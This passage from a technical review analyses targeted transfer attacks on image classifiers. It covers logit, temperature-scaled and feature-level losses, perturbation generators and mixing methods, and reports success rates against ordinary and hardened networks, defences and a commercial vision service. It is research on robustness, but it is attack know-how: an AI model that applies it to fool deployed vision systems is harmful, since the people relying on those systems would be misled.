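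### Hardened victims and a commercial system

Attacks using better losses still rarely succeed against models trained to resist them. Weng and colleagues combined the logit loss, T = 5 and margin rescaling with a stronger input variation, which renders the image on the surface of random three-dimensional objects. Against two adversarially trained Inception networks, no combination of loss and surrogate had a success rate above 1.7%, and every rate was zero with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Against ordinary models, the same attacks often succeeded more than half the time with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

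These low rates depend partly on the surrogates. When Li and colleagues attacked each of three adversarially trained networks, they included the other two among the surrogates. Changing the transfer method mattered much more than changing the loss. Even with these surrogates, the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss reached at most 1.5% with diverse inputs. With translation invariance instead, it reached 8.4% to 18.1%, compared with 6.1% to 13.7% for cross-entropy.

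The transfer rate also depends on how strongly the victim was hardened. The later work by Weng and colleagues used the lightly hardened ResNet-50 as a victim as well as a surrogate. Examples made with the logit loss on an ordinary ResNet-50 transferred to it 34.8% of the time, so not every network trained on attacked images has a rate near 1%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested their attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. They computed perturbations on four surrogates together and counted an attack as successful if the target, or a class with a similar meaning, was among the service's top ten predictions. Out of 100 images, cross-entropy succeeded on 7, Poincaré-plus-triplet on 8 and the logit loss on 18. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test, the logit loss succeeded on 16, T = 5 on 15 and margin rescaling on 12. Temperature scaling outperformed the logit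 loss on single surrogates but not in this test, though 100 images are too few to detect a small advantage.

### Normalised calibration

The 2024 method of Weng and colleagues tries to find a suitable temperature for every surrogate. It divides the logits by

C = (z₍₁₎ − μ) / (σT)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits for the current image. If the highest logit is 20, the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 2 and T is 2, then C is 5 and the loss matches ordinary temperature scaling with T = 5. The constant T in this formula works in the opposite direction from a normal temperature: raising it makes C smaller and the probabilities less even.

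Weng and colleagues averaged the results over sixteen networks, which included the surrogate itself when it was one of the sixteen:

| Surrogate | Logit | T = 5 | T = 10 | Margin rescaling | Normalised calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.8% |
| Hardened ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 58.8% | 57.6% | 58.5% | 60.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2% | 25.5% | 25.7% | 25.4% | 26.1% |
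| Inception-v3 | 9.2% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.4% |

Normalised calibration came first on three of the four surrogates, but it led the next-best loss by only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. A second comparison in the same paper gives lower figures for what appears to be the same attack, 59.6% on the hardened ResNet-50 and 25.3% on DenseNet-121. The lower DenseNet-121 figure would put normalised calibration slightly behind T = 5 and T = 10. Because the gains are small, its practical advantage is that an attacker can use one setting on several surrogates.

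The gain also depends on the rest of the attack. Compared with the logit loss, normalised calibration raised the average success rate in most combinations, by up to 5 points. But it lowered the rate on all four surrogates when the attack averaged gradients over copies of the image at different brightness levels. Weng and colleagues suggest that darkening the copies changes the size of the features, which disrupts the calibration.

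### The ranking in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares these losses under a single set of conditions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and 300 iterations. Its entry for "Logit Margin" covers the work of Weng and colleagues but does not specify which of their three rescaling methods it used. There is no entry for plain cross-entropy. Averaging the published rates by type of victim gives:

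| Loss | ResNet-50 itself | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré-plus-triplet | 100% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 6.6% |
| Logit Margin | 56.5% | 20.0% | 10.2% | 6.2% |

On unseen models, the logit loss and Logit Margin are practically tied, and Poincaré-plus-triplet is well behind. The logit loss averages 11.2% on these models and Poincaré-plus-triplet 4.3%. The benchmark's own averages show a smaller gap, 14.8% to 11.6%, because they include the surrogate.

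Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the final logits. They count Poincaré-plus-triplet as a feature attack, but it uses the final logits and performed worse than the logit loss. The strongest method in this comparison does work on intermediate features, which it mixes with features from other images, and it averaged 37.7% across models, including the surrogate.

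Results on transformers varied widely. The logit loss succeeded on 24.7% of images against Visformer, which combines convolution with the attention mechanism of transformers, but on only 2.4% against ViT, which relies on attention. The average for the five defences is also misleading, because the logit loss succeeded on 32.6% of images against HGD, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification, but on at most 0.1% against any of the other four.

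These rates are far below those in the earlier studies. When images crafted on ResNet-50 were tested on VGG-16, the logit loss succeeded on 62.4% in the experiment by Weng and colleagues and 22.8% in the benchmark. Part of the drop may come from the newer ResNet weights that Wang and colleagues recommend, whose training used more varied images and made the networks more robust. However, the logit loss also failed on 43% of images on the surrogate itself, even though the attack had full access to that network, so the benchmark may understate what the loss can achieve with a better search.

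An attacker could probably gain more by varying the input than by choosing between these two losses. L2T, which transforms the image before each gradient computation, averaged 73.7% on the four transformers in a separate comparison in the same benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Wang and colleagues caution against comparing different types of method directly, since an attacker can combine them.

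## Losses on internal features and trained perturbation generators

The losses compared so far act on a network's final layer, but an attacker can also use a loss on an earlier layer. The features at layer l, written f_l(x), are the list of numbers that the layer outputs for an image x. The attacker tries to give the perturbed image the features that images of the target class normally produce at that layer, hoping that other networks have learned similar intermediate features, even if they combine them into logits differently.

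The simplest loss on internal features is the Euclidean distance between the perturbed image's features and those of one photograph of the target class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* that this approach depends on a careful choice of photograph and that its success rate on ImageNet was low.

### Modelling the target class at a hidden layer

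Their feature distribution attack replaces the single photograph with a model of the whole class. The attacker passes the ImageNet training images through the surrogate up to layer l, then trains an auxiliary classifier on the resulting features to estimate g_t, the probability that an image belongs to the target class. With both networks fixed, the attacker perturbs the image to raise g_t. One variant also lowers g_s, the same probability for the source class, and another rewards any change from the original features.

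| Attack | Quantity to maximise | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack on the output | Target class at the output | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Basic feature attack | g_t | 18.1% | 12.6% |
| With source suppression | 0.8 g_t − 0.2 g_s | 23.4% | 15.9% |
| With feature disruption | g_t + η · ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖₂ / ‖f_l(x)‖₂ | 30.9% | 24.3% |

These are targeted transfer rates with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a target chosen at random from all 1,000 classes. Moving an image away from its source class is easier than reaching the target class. In transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, source suppression caused more misclassifications than feature disruption (91.9% versus 81.7%) but reached the target class less often.

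The constant η is only one millionth, so it is surprising that the disruption term helps so much. This may be because the attack in practice minimises −log g_t, whose gradient saturates, shrinking as g_t approaches one. The disruption term would then have almost no influence until the auxiliary classifier's output g_t was very close to one. After that, it could determine the direction of the remaining steps, because the attack rescales every gradient before adding it to the momentum.

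The output-layer attack in the table is a weak baseline because every attack ran for only ten iterations. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, 43.5% of the adversarial examples made with the logit loss, 300 iterations and diverse inputs transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50. The test images differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the apparent advantage of attacking hidden layers came from stopping the output-layer attack early.

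The feature distribution attack also needs a labelled dataset and one auxiliary classifier for each target class and layer. Each classifier has two hidden layers of 200 units and takes an entire feature map as input. Near the end of ResNet-50's third group of layers, a 224 by 224 image produces about 200,000 features, so the classifier's first layer alone needs about 40 million weights, compared with about 26 million in all of ResNet-50. Training these classifiers is practical for one target class but takes a lot of computation for 1,000.

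### Choosing the layer

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked each surrogate at several depths. The best layer was at the end of the third of DenseNet-121's four blocks, and near the end of the third of ResNet-50's four groups. For each surrogate, the same layer was best against every victim they tried. An attacker can therefore look for a good layer by testing on any other available network, although this evidence comes from only three architectures.

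Attacks on early layers made the features there resemble the target's, but the resemblance weakened in deeper layers. Victim models often misclassified the resulting images, but not as the target. Attacks on the last layers strongly changed the surrogate's final features but did not necessarily change the victim's. Inkawhich and colleagues also measured how closely the auxiliary classifiers agreed with the surrogate's output. Agreement rose sharply just after the best layer to attack, which fits their view that later features are increasingly specific to one network.

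Choosing the best layer cannot make up for a poor surrogate. In a ten-class test, VGG-19's best layer gave an average targeted transfer rate of 2.3%, compared with 34% for DenseNet-121 and 18% for ResNet-50. VGG-19's features separated the classes less clearly. Perturbations computed on VGG-19 raised the target probability by at most about 40 percentage points at any layer of a victim model, compared with about 80 for the other two surrogates.

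### Matching an image to its own crops

Self-universality needs no target images or auxiliary classifier. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, started from universal perturbations, each of which works on many images. They computed one perturbation per image on DenseNet-121 and counted how many other images it moved to the target class. Perturbations computed with diverse inputs, translation invariance and momentum worked on more images than those from a plain iterated attack, and they also transfer better. Comparing two attack methods gives only weak evidence of a general link between universality and transfer, but the idea led to a useful loss.

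At each iteration, the attacker cuts a random crop covering a tenth of the original image, enlarges it to full size and adds the same perturbation δ to both the whole image x and the crop x_c. The loss is

L = J(x + δ, t) + J(x_c + δ, t) − λ · cos( f_l(x + δ), f_l(x_c + δ) )

where J is an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy, and cos is the cosine similarity between the two sets of features. The crop and the whole image show different things, so the easiest way to make their features agree is to let the perturbation dominate both. Wei and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and took the features from the third of four candidate depths, the same block of DenseNet-121 that suited the feature distribution attack. Each iteration processes two images instead of one, and an attack took 2.3 seconds per image.

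| Surrogate and victim | Cross-entropy | With self-universality | Logit loss | With self-universality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 44.3% | 54.2% | 71.8% | 75.5% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 18.4% | 39.4% | 43.7% | 50.2% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 10.6% | 32.4% | 38.1% | 45.2% |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.4% | 3.2% | 13.7% | 16.1% |
| Three surrogates together, average | 38.5% | 54.5% | 65.9% | 69.2% |

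These results are after 300 iterations. Self-universality needs many iterations to help. After 20 iterations, adding it to cross-entropy lowered the success rate from 27.1% to 6.2% when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Even after 300 iterations, the logit loss alone beat cross-entropy with self-universality in every row.

When several surrogates are used, the gain over the logit loss is small. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the logit term, which can grow without limit, while cosine similarity cannot exceed one. The attack can therefore always reduce the total loss by raising the target's logit, so it does little to increase the similarity.

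The explanation is more convincing in terms of gradients, since the attack never uses the loss value. The logit loss's gradient does not shrink as the surrogate grows more confident, so a similarity term with a weight of 0.001 can rarely change the sign of a pixel's gradient. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the target's logit falls below 0.001 in magnitude once the surrogate is more than 99.9% certain of the target, and the similarity term can start to change the attack's direction. If this is right, a larger λ might improve results with the logit loss. Wei and colleagues chose λ using cross-entropy, so their results don't show whether it would.

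They also measured the effect of each of the method's two parts, again with cross-entropy. Adding the crop alone raised the average transfer rate from 9.8% to 10.9%, and adding the similarity term raised it to 15.6%.

### Fine-tuning a finished perturbation

Another approach is to run an ordinary attack first and then continue for a few steps with a loss on hidden features. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, describe and extend a method that works as follows:

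1. Take the finished adversarial image, hide random patches of it, and compute the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the features at layer k. Averaging over many random masks gives each feature a weight a_t, showing how much it supports the target class.
2. Do the same for the source class on the original image, which gives weights a_s.
3. Starting from the finished adversarial image, minimise L = −(a_t − 0.2 a_s) · f_k(x + δ) for ten iterations, staying within the original budget.

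Suppose one feature has a target weight of 0.8 and a source weight of 0, and another has a target weight of 0.1 and a source weight of 0.5. Their combined weights are 0.8 and 0, so the attack raises the first feature and ignores the second. The weights stay fixed during fine-tuning, so the gradient with respect to the features does not shrink.

Zeng and colleagues noticed that the image tends to circle the edge of a good region during these steps. They therefore average the successive images, giving later ones more weight, instead of keeping only the last. The average stays within an L-infinity budget because every image in it does. The method needs no extra data or trained networks, and most of the computation it adds is for the gradients of the masked copies.

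From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, the targeted transfer rates were:

| Starting loss | No fine-tuning | Intermediate level attack | Feature fine-tuning | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.3% | 27.6% | 34.8% | 50.3% |
| Logit | 37.1% | 49.7% | 49.3% | 53.2% |

The intermediate level attack, an older alternative, pushes the features further in the direction the first attack moved them. It still more than doubled the rate achieved with cross-entropy.

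With averaging, cross-entropy trailed the logit loss by 2.9 percentage points, down from 25.8, so the first loss had little lasting effect on this pair. Fine-tuning can rewrite much of the first perturbation, because ten steps of size 2 can move a colour value by 20, and a budget of 16 allows a range only 32 wide.

The choice of first loss mattered more elsewhere. After fine-tuning with averaging, the logit loss still had a higher success rate than cross-entropy on all twelve pairs of surrogate and victim, by 0.6 to 12.3 points. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 0.3% to 5.9% for cross-entropy and from 10.2% to 16.9% for the logit loss. The attacker computes the target weights on the starting image, so a poor starting image may give poor estimates of which features matter.

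Fine-tuning also helps less when the starting attack is already strong. With a slightly hardened ResNet-50 as the surrogate, attacks using the logit loss transferred to DenseNet-121 78.6% of the time. Ordinary feature fine-tuning lowered this to 76.0%, and averaging brought it to 79.3%.

### Mixing in clean features

Feature mixing keeps the loss at the output and interferes with the hidden layers instead. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, call their version Clean Feature Mixup. The attacker first passes a batch of unaltered images through the surrogate and stores their features at the deeper convolutional layers and the fully connected layers. During the attack, each of these layers randomly decides whether to replace its current features f with

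f′ = (1 − α) f + α f_clean

The stored features f_clean come from a random image in the batch, which can be the attacked image. The mixing ratio α is random and differs between channels (the feature maps that make up a layer's output).

Suppose the attack has raised a feature from 2 to 10. If α is 0.5 and the clean features come from the same image, the next layer receives 6, so half the change is lost. An attack that relies on a few features fails whenever the mixing weakens them, so the optimiser has to find a perturbation that works through many features. Clean features from another image push the prediction toward that image's class, and the attack must overcome that too. Mixing requires one extra forward pass to store the features, a little more computation at each iteration, and a batch of other images, which need no labels.

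Byun and colleagues used the logit loss throughout. *Everywhere Attack* reports that, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate model, adding feature mixing to the logit loss raised the transfer rate from 9.1% to 41.4% on Inception-v3 and from 13.4% to 41.5% on Swin, a transformer. The gain on DenseNet-121 was smaller, from 70.0% to 83.3%, so feature mixing helped most where the logit loss alone did worst. A later method, in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024), combines the random clean features with feature perturbations chosen for the attack.

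### Training a generator

All these attacks optimise each image separately. An attacker can instead train a generator network against a surrogate model for one target class. The trained generator then outputs a perturbed version of any image in a single pass.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, train theirs to make the surrogate respond to perturbed images as it does to real images of the target class. Let p be the softmax of the surrogate's output for a perturbed image, and q the softmax for a real target image. The main loss compares them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, in both directions:

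L = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ) + Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ / pⱼ)

An added term applies the same loss to rotated, cropped or recoloured source images. Another compares similarities within a batch, so that perturbed images resemble their altered copies about as much as real target images resemble one another.

Naseer and colleagues describe this as matching features without class boundaries, but whether it does so depends on the surrogate. A surrogate trained on ImageNet labels has 1,000 outputs, one per class, so the matching takes place at the logits. The second sum in the formula is then close to ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient with respect to logit zᵢ is pᵢ − qᵢ, which is the cross-entropy gradient with the one-hot target replaced by the probabilities of a real photograph. The loss matches internal features, in this section's sense, only if the surrogate was trained without labels. That option is useful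 because cross-entropy cannot be computed for a network with no classes.

Weng and colleagues tested how much the matching loss contributes. They trained generators against ResNet-50 with different losses, keeping the other settings the same, and averaged over ten target classes with a budget of 16/255:

| Generator loss | Average including ResNet-50 | Average over the four other networks |
|---|---|---|
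| Distribution matching | 83.12% | 79.65% |
| Cross-entropy | 80.20% | 75.97% |
| Cross-entropy at T = 5 | 91.98% | 90.18% |

The published averages include the surrogate, but the losses rank the same without it. Distribution matching was slightly better than plain cross-entropy, and dividing the logits by a temperature of 5 was much better than either. The gradient formula suggests that this is because the matching loss can't fall any further once the surrogate's output equals that for a real photograph, whereas a higher temperature keeps pushing the logit margin up. The test covers only one surrogate and convolutional victim models, two of which are related to ResNet-50.

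Cross-entropy at T = 5 also needs no images of the target class, provided the surrogate already recognises that class. Naseer and colleagues used 1,300 images of each target class, along with 50,000 source images. The source images can be quite different from those the attacker will perturb. When Weng and colleagues trained on paintings and tested on photographs, T = 5 still averaged 89.70% across models, including the surrogate.

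Training a generator takes 20 passes over the source images, which puts about two million images through the surrogate, counting the altered copies. An iterative attack of 300 steps would reach that number after attacking nearly 7,000 images. A generator therefore needs less computation than an iterative attack for many images with one target, but more for a few images with many targets.

Generators do not clearly beat a good iterative attack. Zeng and colleagues compared Naseer's generators with the logit loss plus averaged fine-tuning, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten targets. At a budget of 16, the generators averaged 64.9% success and the iterative attack 59.1%, and the whole advantage came from Inception-v3. At a budget of 8, the averages were 29.5% and 30.6%. A single generator trained for all ten targets fell from 51.5% at a budget of 16 to 6.3% at a budget of 8. Zeng and colleagues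 attribute the decline to the generators' reliance on patterns that resemble the target class, which need a larger budget.

What happens when the attacker has only one target image? Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, study this case with pre-trained encoders, networks that output features for other people to build classifiers on. Their generator minimises

L = 2 · ‖E(x′) − E(x_t)‖₂ + ‖x′ − x‖₂

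where E is the encoder, x′ the perturbed image and x_t the chosen target image. The attacker has the encoder itself but does not know the classifier built on it. With generators trained on CIFAR-10 images, the average success rate over ten encoders was 100% when the classifier also worked on CIFAR-10. It was 60.8% on a dataset of animal photographs, and ranged from 21% to 98% depending on the encoder. Training the generator on the animal photographs raised the average to 97.7%. One target image can therefore be enough when the attacker has the right encoder and suitable source images. The poor record of single-photograph matching in transfer attacks suggests that it is much less reliable when the victim computes different features.

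### Victims unlike the surrogate

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests these methods on a wider range of victims. Averaging its results by type of network, without ResNet-50, gives:

| Method | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 19.6% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| Self-universality | 5.3% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Feature fine-tuning | 10.7% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
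| Feature mixing | 54.7% | 42.4% | 21.6% |
| Distribution-matching generator | 52.3% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Two-discriminator generator (M3D) | 76.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% |

M3D trains its generator against two surrogates and reduces the disagreement between them, which discourages perturbations that exploit only one. Its relative lead over the distribution-matching generator is largest on ViT. The comparison between generators and iterative attacks is less certain. The distribution-matching generator did no better on ResNet-50, the benchmark's default surrogate, than on VGG-16 (71.1% and 71.8%), whereas Weng and colleagues measured 97% on ResNet-50. The benchmark may have used generators trained on another network or on older ResNet weights.

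In the benchmark, self-universality and feature fine-tuning did worse than the logit loss, contrary to the results of papers that tested them as additions to other attacks. Like the Poincaré-plus-triplet result, this weakens the benchmark's claim that feature attacks consistently beat logit attacks. The results may differ because Wei et al. and Zeng et al. combined their losses with diverse inputs, translation invariance and momentum, while the benchmark uses only momentum by default. The benchmark also describes self-universality with cross-entropy, which is the less effective pairing.

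Even a good match to the target's features can fail if it is in the wrong part of the image. *Everywhere Attack* compares the regions that different networks rely on to recognise the target class in a perturbed image. When VGG-16 was the surrogate and the loss was cross-entropy, its regions covered an average of 38% of ResNet-50's and 25% of Inception-v3's over 200 images. Attacking many blocks of the image separately, as well as the whole image, raised the coverage to 65% and 50%. Combined with feature mixing on ResNet-50, this raised the transfer rate to Swin from 41.5% to 54.2%.

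Most defences still stopped all of these methods. M3D succeeded on 80.2% of images against HGD, the denoising defence that was also vulnerable to the logit loss, but on at most 3.5% against each of the other four defences in the benchmark. Feature mixing succeeded on less than 1% of images against each of those four.

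## How the loss shapes the pattern of the perturbation

An L-infinity budget limits how much each colour value can change, but not the pattern the changes form. Two losses with the same budget can therefore produce perturbations that look quite different. The loss affects which values go up and which go down, and so whether the perturbation looks like fine static, coarse blotches or fragments of the target class.

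### What one can measure

Most papers simply print pictures of their perturbations. At least five properties can be put into numbers:

- **Spatial frequency** is how rapidly the perturbation alternates across the image. A Fourier transform splits it into fine and coarse waves and gives the energy in each. If every value is either +16 or −16, the total energy is fixed, so a change of loss can only move energy from some frequencies to others.
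- **Smoothness** compares neighbouring pixels. In a row of eight values that alternate between +16 and −16, all seven neighbouring pairs differ. If the first four values are +16 and the last four are −16, only one pair differs. The two rows have the same L-infinity norm and the same L2 norm.
- **Location** is how much of the perturbation falls on the object, the background, edges or flat areas.
- **Similarity across source images** is how much perturbations for the same target resemble one another when the attacker computes them on different photographs. A related test adds one perturbation to many photographs and counts how often it works.
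- **The class of the perturbation alone** is what a classifier outputs for the perturbation on a plain grey background. This is a weak test if the attacker computed the perturbation on grey with the same classifier, because the attack was then optimised to pass it.

The logit loss uses only the gradient of the target's logit. Cross-entropy starts with roughly that gradient minus the gradient of the source's logit, so it also removes the features the network uses to recognise the source class. Part of a cross-entropy perturbation should therefore depend on the source class, while logit-loss perturbations should be more alike from one photograph to the next. This is only a tendency, because the gradient of the target's logit also depends on the photograph.

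### Universal perturbations from a grey image

Zhao and colleagues ran their usual attack on a plain grey image instead of a photograph. Every colour value in the image was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack ran for 300 iterations with a budget of 16. They then added the resulting perturbation to 1,000 photographs and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. They repeated this with each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the target, giving a million perturbed photographs for each loss and network. Most earlier methods for targeted universal perturbations had to optimise over a large collection of images.

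| Network | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7% | 21.8% |
| VGG-16 | 20.1% | 65.9% |

This is the cleanest comparison of losses in this area. The network, starting image, budget, number of iterations and input transformations were the same for both, so the loss accounts for the difference. These rates appear to be for the network on which the attacker computed the perturbation, and a pattern that dominates most photographs for that network may have little effect on another. VGG-16, for example, has by far the highest rate here but is a poor surrogate for attacking other networks.

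The rates do not show that the logit-loss patterns look more like the target, because a stronger pattern would also work on more photographs. On a grey image, the target has little competition from other classes and soon has nearly all the probability, but on a photograph the same pattern has to overcome the source class's high logit. The logit loss keeps raising the target's logit even after the target is the predicted class on grey, whereas cross-entropy reaches the ceiling that Ozbulak and colleagues described.

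Zhao and colleagues compare pictures of VGG-16 perturbations for several classes and judge that the logit-loss ones look more like the target. They did not ask observers to name the patterns or run the patterns through an independent classifier, and the two losses differ most on VGG-16. The claim is probably true for that network, but it is untested for the others.

A pattern that readers can make out in such a picture, for example feathers, may not be visible in the attacked photograph. A budget of 16 limits a perturbation to a range of 32 colour steps. Stretching that range to the full 255 for display raises the contrast about eightfold, and the picture leaves out the photograph, whose texture would make the pattern harder to see. Zhao and colleagues do not expect target-like patterns to change people's judgements when the budget is small.

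In their attacks with no perturbation limit, the target's features are visible in the image without amplification, and they conclude that targeted transfer relies on features that different networks and people share. The images fit that conclusion, but an attack with no limit and no photograph to preserve can change the image much more freely. The resemblance may be far weaker with a perturbation limit of 16.

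They also consider the unbounded patterns from the generators of Naseer and colleagues clearer than their own. As in the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, halving the budget from 16 to 8 reduced the success rate of the generators more than that of the logit loss. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the rate fell from 79.6% to 37.5% with the generators and from 75.9% to 44.5% with the logit loss.

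### Which input the network responds to

An attacked photograph is the sum of two inputs, the photograph and the perturbation. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, asked which of the two determines the network's output. They pass the photograph, the perturbation and the sum through the network separately and treat each set of logits as a vector. They then compute the Pearson correlation between the sum's logits and those of each part. For logit vectors u and v, this is

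r = Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √( Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)² · Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)² )

where ū and v̄ are the averages over all classes. A value near 1 means that the two inputs raise and lower the same classes.

Suppose the photograph alone gives logits of 8, 2 and 1 for the source class, the target class and a third class, the perturbation alone gives 1, 9 and 2, and the two together give 2, 12 and 1. The logits for the combined image have a correlation of 0.98 with those for the perturbation and −0.30 with those for the photograph, so the network is responding almost entirely to the perturbation.

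According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Zhang and colleagues found that images attacked with universal perturbations correlate strongly with the perturbations and only weakly with the clean images. They conclude that universal perturbations contain dominant features and that photographs act like noise to them. If so, the attacker's choice of photographs to optimise over should hardly matter. So they computed targeted universal perturbations using random source images instead of the network's training data, and say they were the first to do so. The grey-image attack goes further and uses no photographs at all.

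Some of the imbalance is expected because an attacker optimises a universal perturbation to give the same result on every photograph, so a successful one must affect the network's output more than most photographs do. The correlation also measures only the network's response, so it can't show what the pattern looks like. Static could dominate the logits as well as a drawing of a goose could.

*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) later applied the same measure to different losses and found that perturbations aimed at the class "goose" looked very similar under three of them. On ImageNet, the logits for the cross-entropy perturbation correlated at 0.90 with those for a Carlini–Wagner margin loss and at 0.92 with those for the third loss. The paper concludes that the choice of loss has little effect on targeted universal perturbations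 trained on the same network.

This can be reconciled with the grey-image experiment, which it seems to contradict, because correlation ignores scale. If one perturbation gives logits of 1, 9 and 2 and another gives 2, 18 and 4, the correlation between the two sets is exactly 1, but the target's lead is twice as large in the second. Two losses could therefore produce much the same pattern at different strengths and have very different success rates.

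The training images may matter too. When an attacker optimises over many photographs, the perturbation always still fails on some of them, so cross-entropy keeps a useful gradient. On a single grey image, the attack succeeds early, and after that only the logit loss has a gradient towards the target that is as strong as before. The margin loss is also different from the target-only logit loss, so the 0.90 is not a result for the pair of losses that Zhao and colleagues compared. On present evidence, the loss clearly affects how strongly a universal perturbation points to the target, but it is much less certain whether it affects what the perturbation looks like.

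### Other causes of smooth or target-like patterns

Several settings besides the loss can change the pattern, and papers often vary them together.

Gradient smoothing shapes the pattern of the perturbation most directly. The translation-invariant method blurs the gradient before taking its sign, which makes the perturbation smoother under any loss. If five neighbouring entries are 5, 5, −1, 5 and 5, averaging each with its two neighbours turns the middle one into 3, so that pixel now moves in the same direction as its neighbours.

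Diverse inputs probably have a similar effect through a different mechanism. Resizing an image blends neighbouring pixels, which weakens a pattern that alternates at every pixel, so a perturbation optimized to work under random resizing should have a coarser structure. More iterations should strengthen this effect, and a larger budget increases the pattern's contrast.

The pattern also depends on the network. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reviews evidence that normally trained models are especially sensitive to high-frequency perturbations and rely on high-frequency features. Every loss computed from the logits sends its gradient back through the same layers, so on a normally trained network all of these losses should produce perturbations with a good deal of fine detail.

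Adding a term to the loss can easily change where the perturbation falls. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) compares the same attack on internal features with and without a term that preserves the image's low-frequency content. Without the term, the perturbation tended to fall on the object and on some smooth parts of the background. With it, the perturbation gradually moved to edges and complex textures, and the measure of low-frequency distortion fell from 1.05 to 0.06 on ImageNet.

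### A logit loss with a smoothness term

A smoothness term can also serve transfer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, argue that networks differ in their sensitivity to high frequencies, so fine noise tends to exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. Their attack is untargeted and works on satellite and aerial images of ships and aircraft. It maximises

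L = −z_y + λ · ‖K ∗ δ‖₁

where z_y is the logit of the true class, K ∗ δ is the perturbation after a filter has replaced each value with the average of its neighbourhood, and λ is 200.

The paper describes the second term as a penalty on high frequencies, but the formula as printed rewards low ones. Suppose the filter averages 3 by 3 pixels and the perturbation is a fine checkerboard of +16 and −16. Each window contains five values of one sign and four of the other, so the average has a magnitude of only 1.8. A flat patch of +16 averages 16, so the attack gains nine times as much from it. Under an L-infinity limit, penalising high frequencies and rewarding low ones have much the same effect, because a pixel that changes in the same direction as its neighbours cannot also alternate with them.

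Targeted attacks usually minimise their loss, so one that borrows this term must subtract it, giving −z_t − λ‖K ∗ δ‖₁. Keeping the plus sign would penalise smooth patches and favour the noise the term was meant to remove.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the loss separately on the ship images. The budget was 16, with 30 iterations and 25 transformed copies of the image for each gradient. Averaging their success rates over the five networks other than the surrogate gives:

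| Surrogate | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | Logit loss with smoothness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 43.3% | 44.2% | 51.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.4% | 90.4% | 92.6% |

With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, adding the smoothness term raised the success rate by about 7 points, while switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss raised it by only 1. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, most of the smoothness term's gain came from a single victim model, Inception-ResNet-v2, where the success rate rose from 60.5% to 69.9%. The success rate against the other four victims was already close to 100%.

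No single degree of smoothing seems likely to work best against every network. In attacks from ResNet-34 on the aircraft images, success against five of the networks stayed above 90% up to λ = 200 and then declined. Against Inception-ResNet-v2, success rose from 47% with no smoothing to 75% at λ = 400.

The study measures misclassification but does not report the perturbations' frequency content, so the link between smoother perturbations and better transfer remains an inference from the formula. It also provides no evidence on whether the perturbations resemble a target, because the attack only lowers the true class's logit. The feature attack with the low-frequency constraint pushed its perturbation toward fine detail to hide it, whereas this term pushes toward coarse structure to help it transfer. An attacker who wants a perturbation that is both hidden and transferable may have to compromise.

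### Networks with object-like gradients

Adversarial training can change the pattern even when the loss stays the same. The gradients of adversarially trained networks often resemble objects, a property researchers call perceptually aligned gradients. If the surrogate was adversarially trained, a perturbation that looks like the target is therefore weak evidence about the loss.

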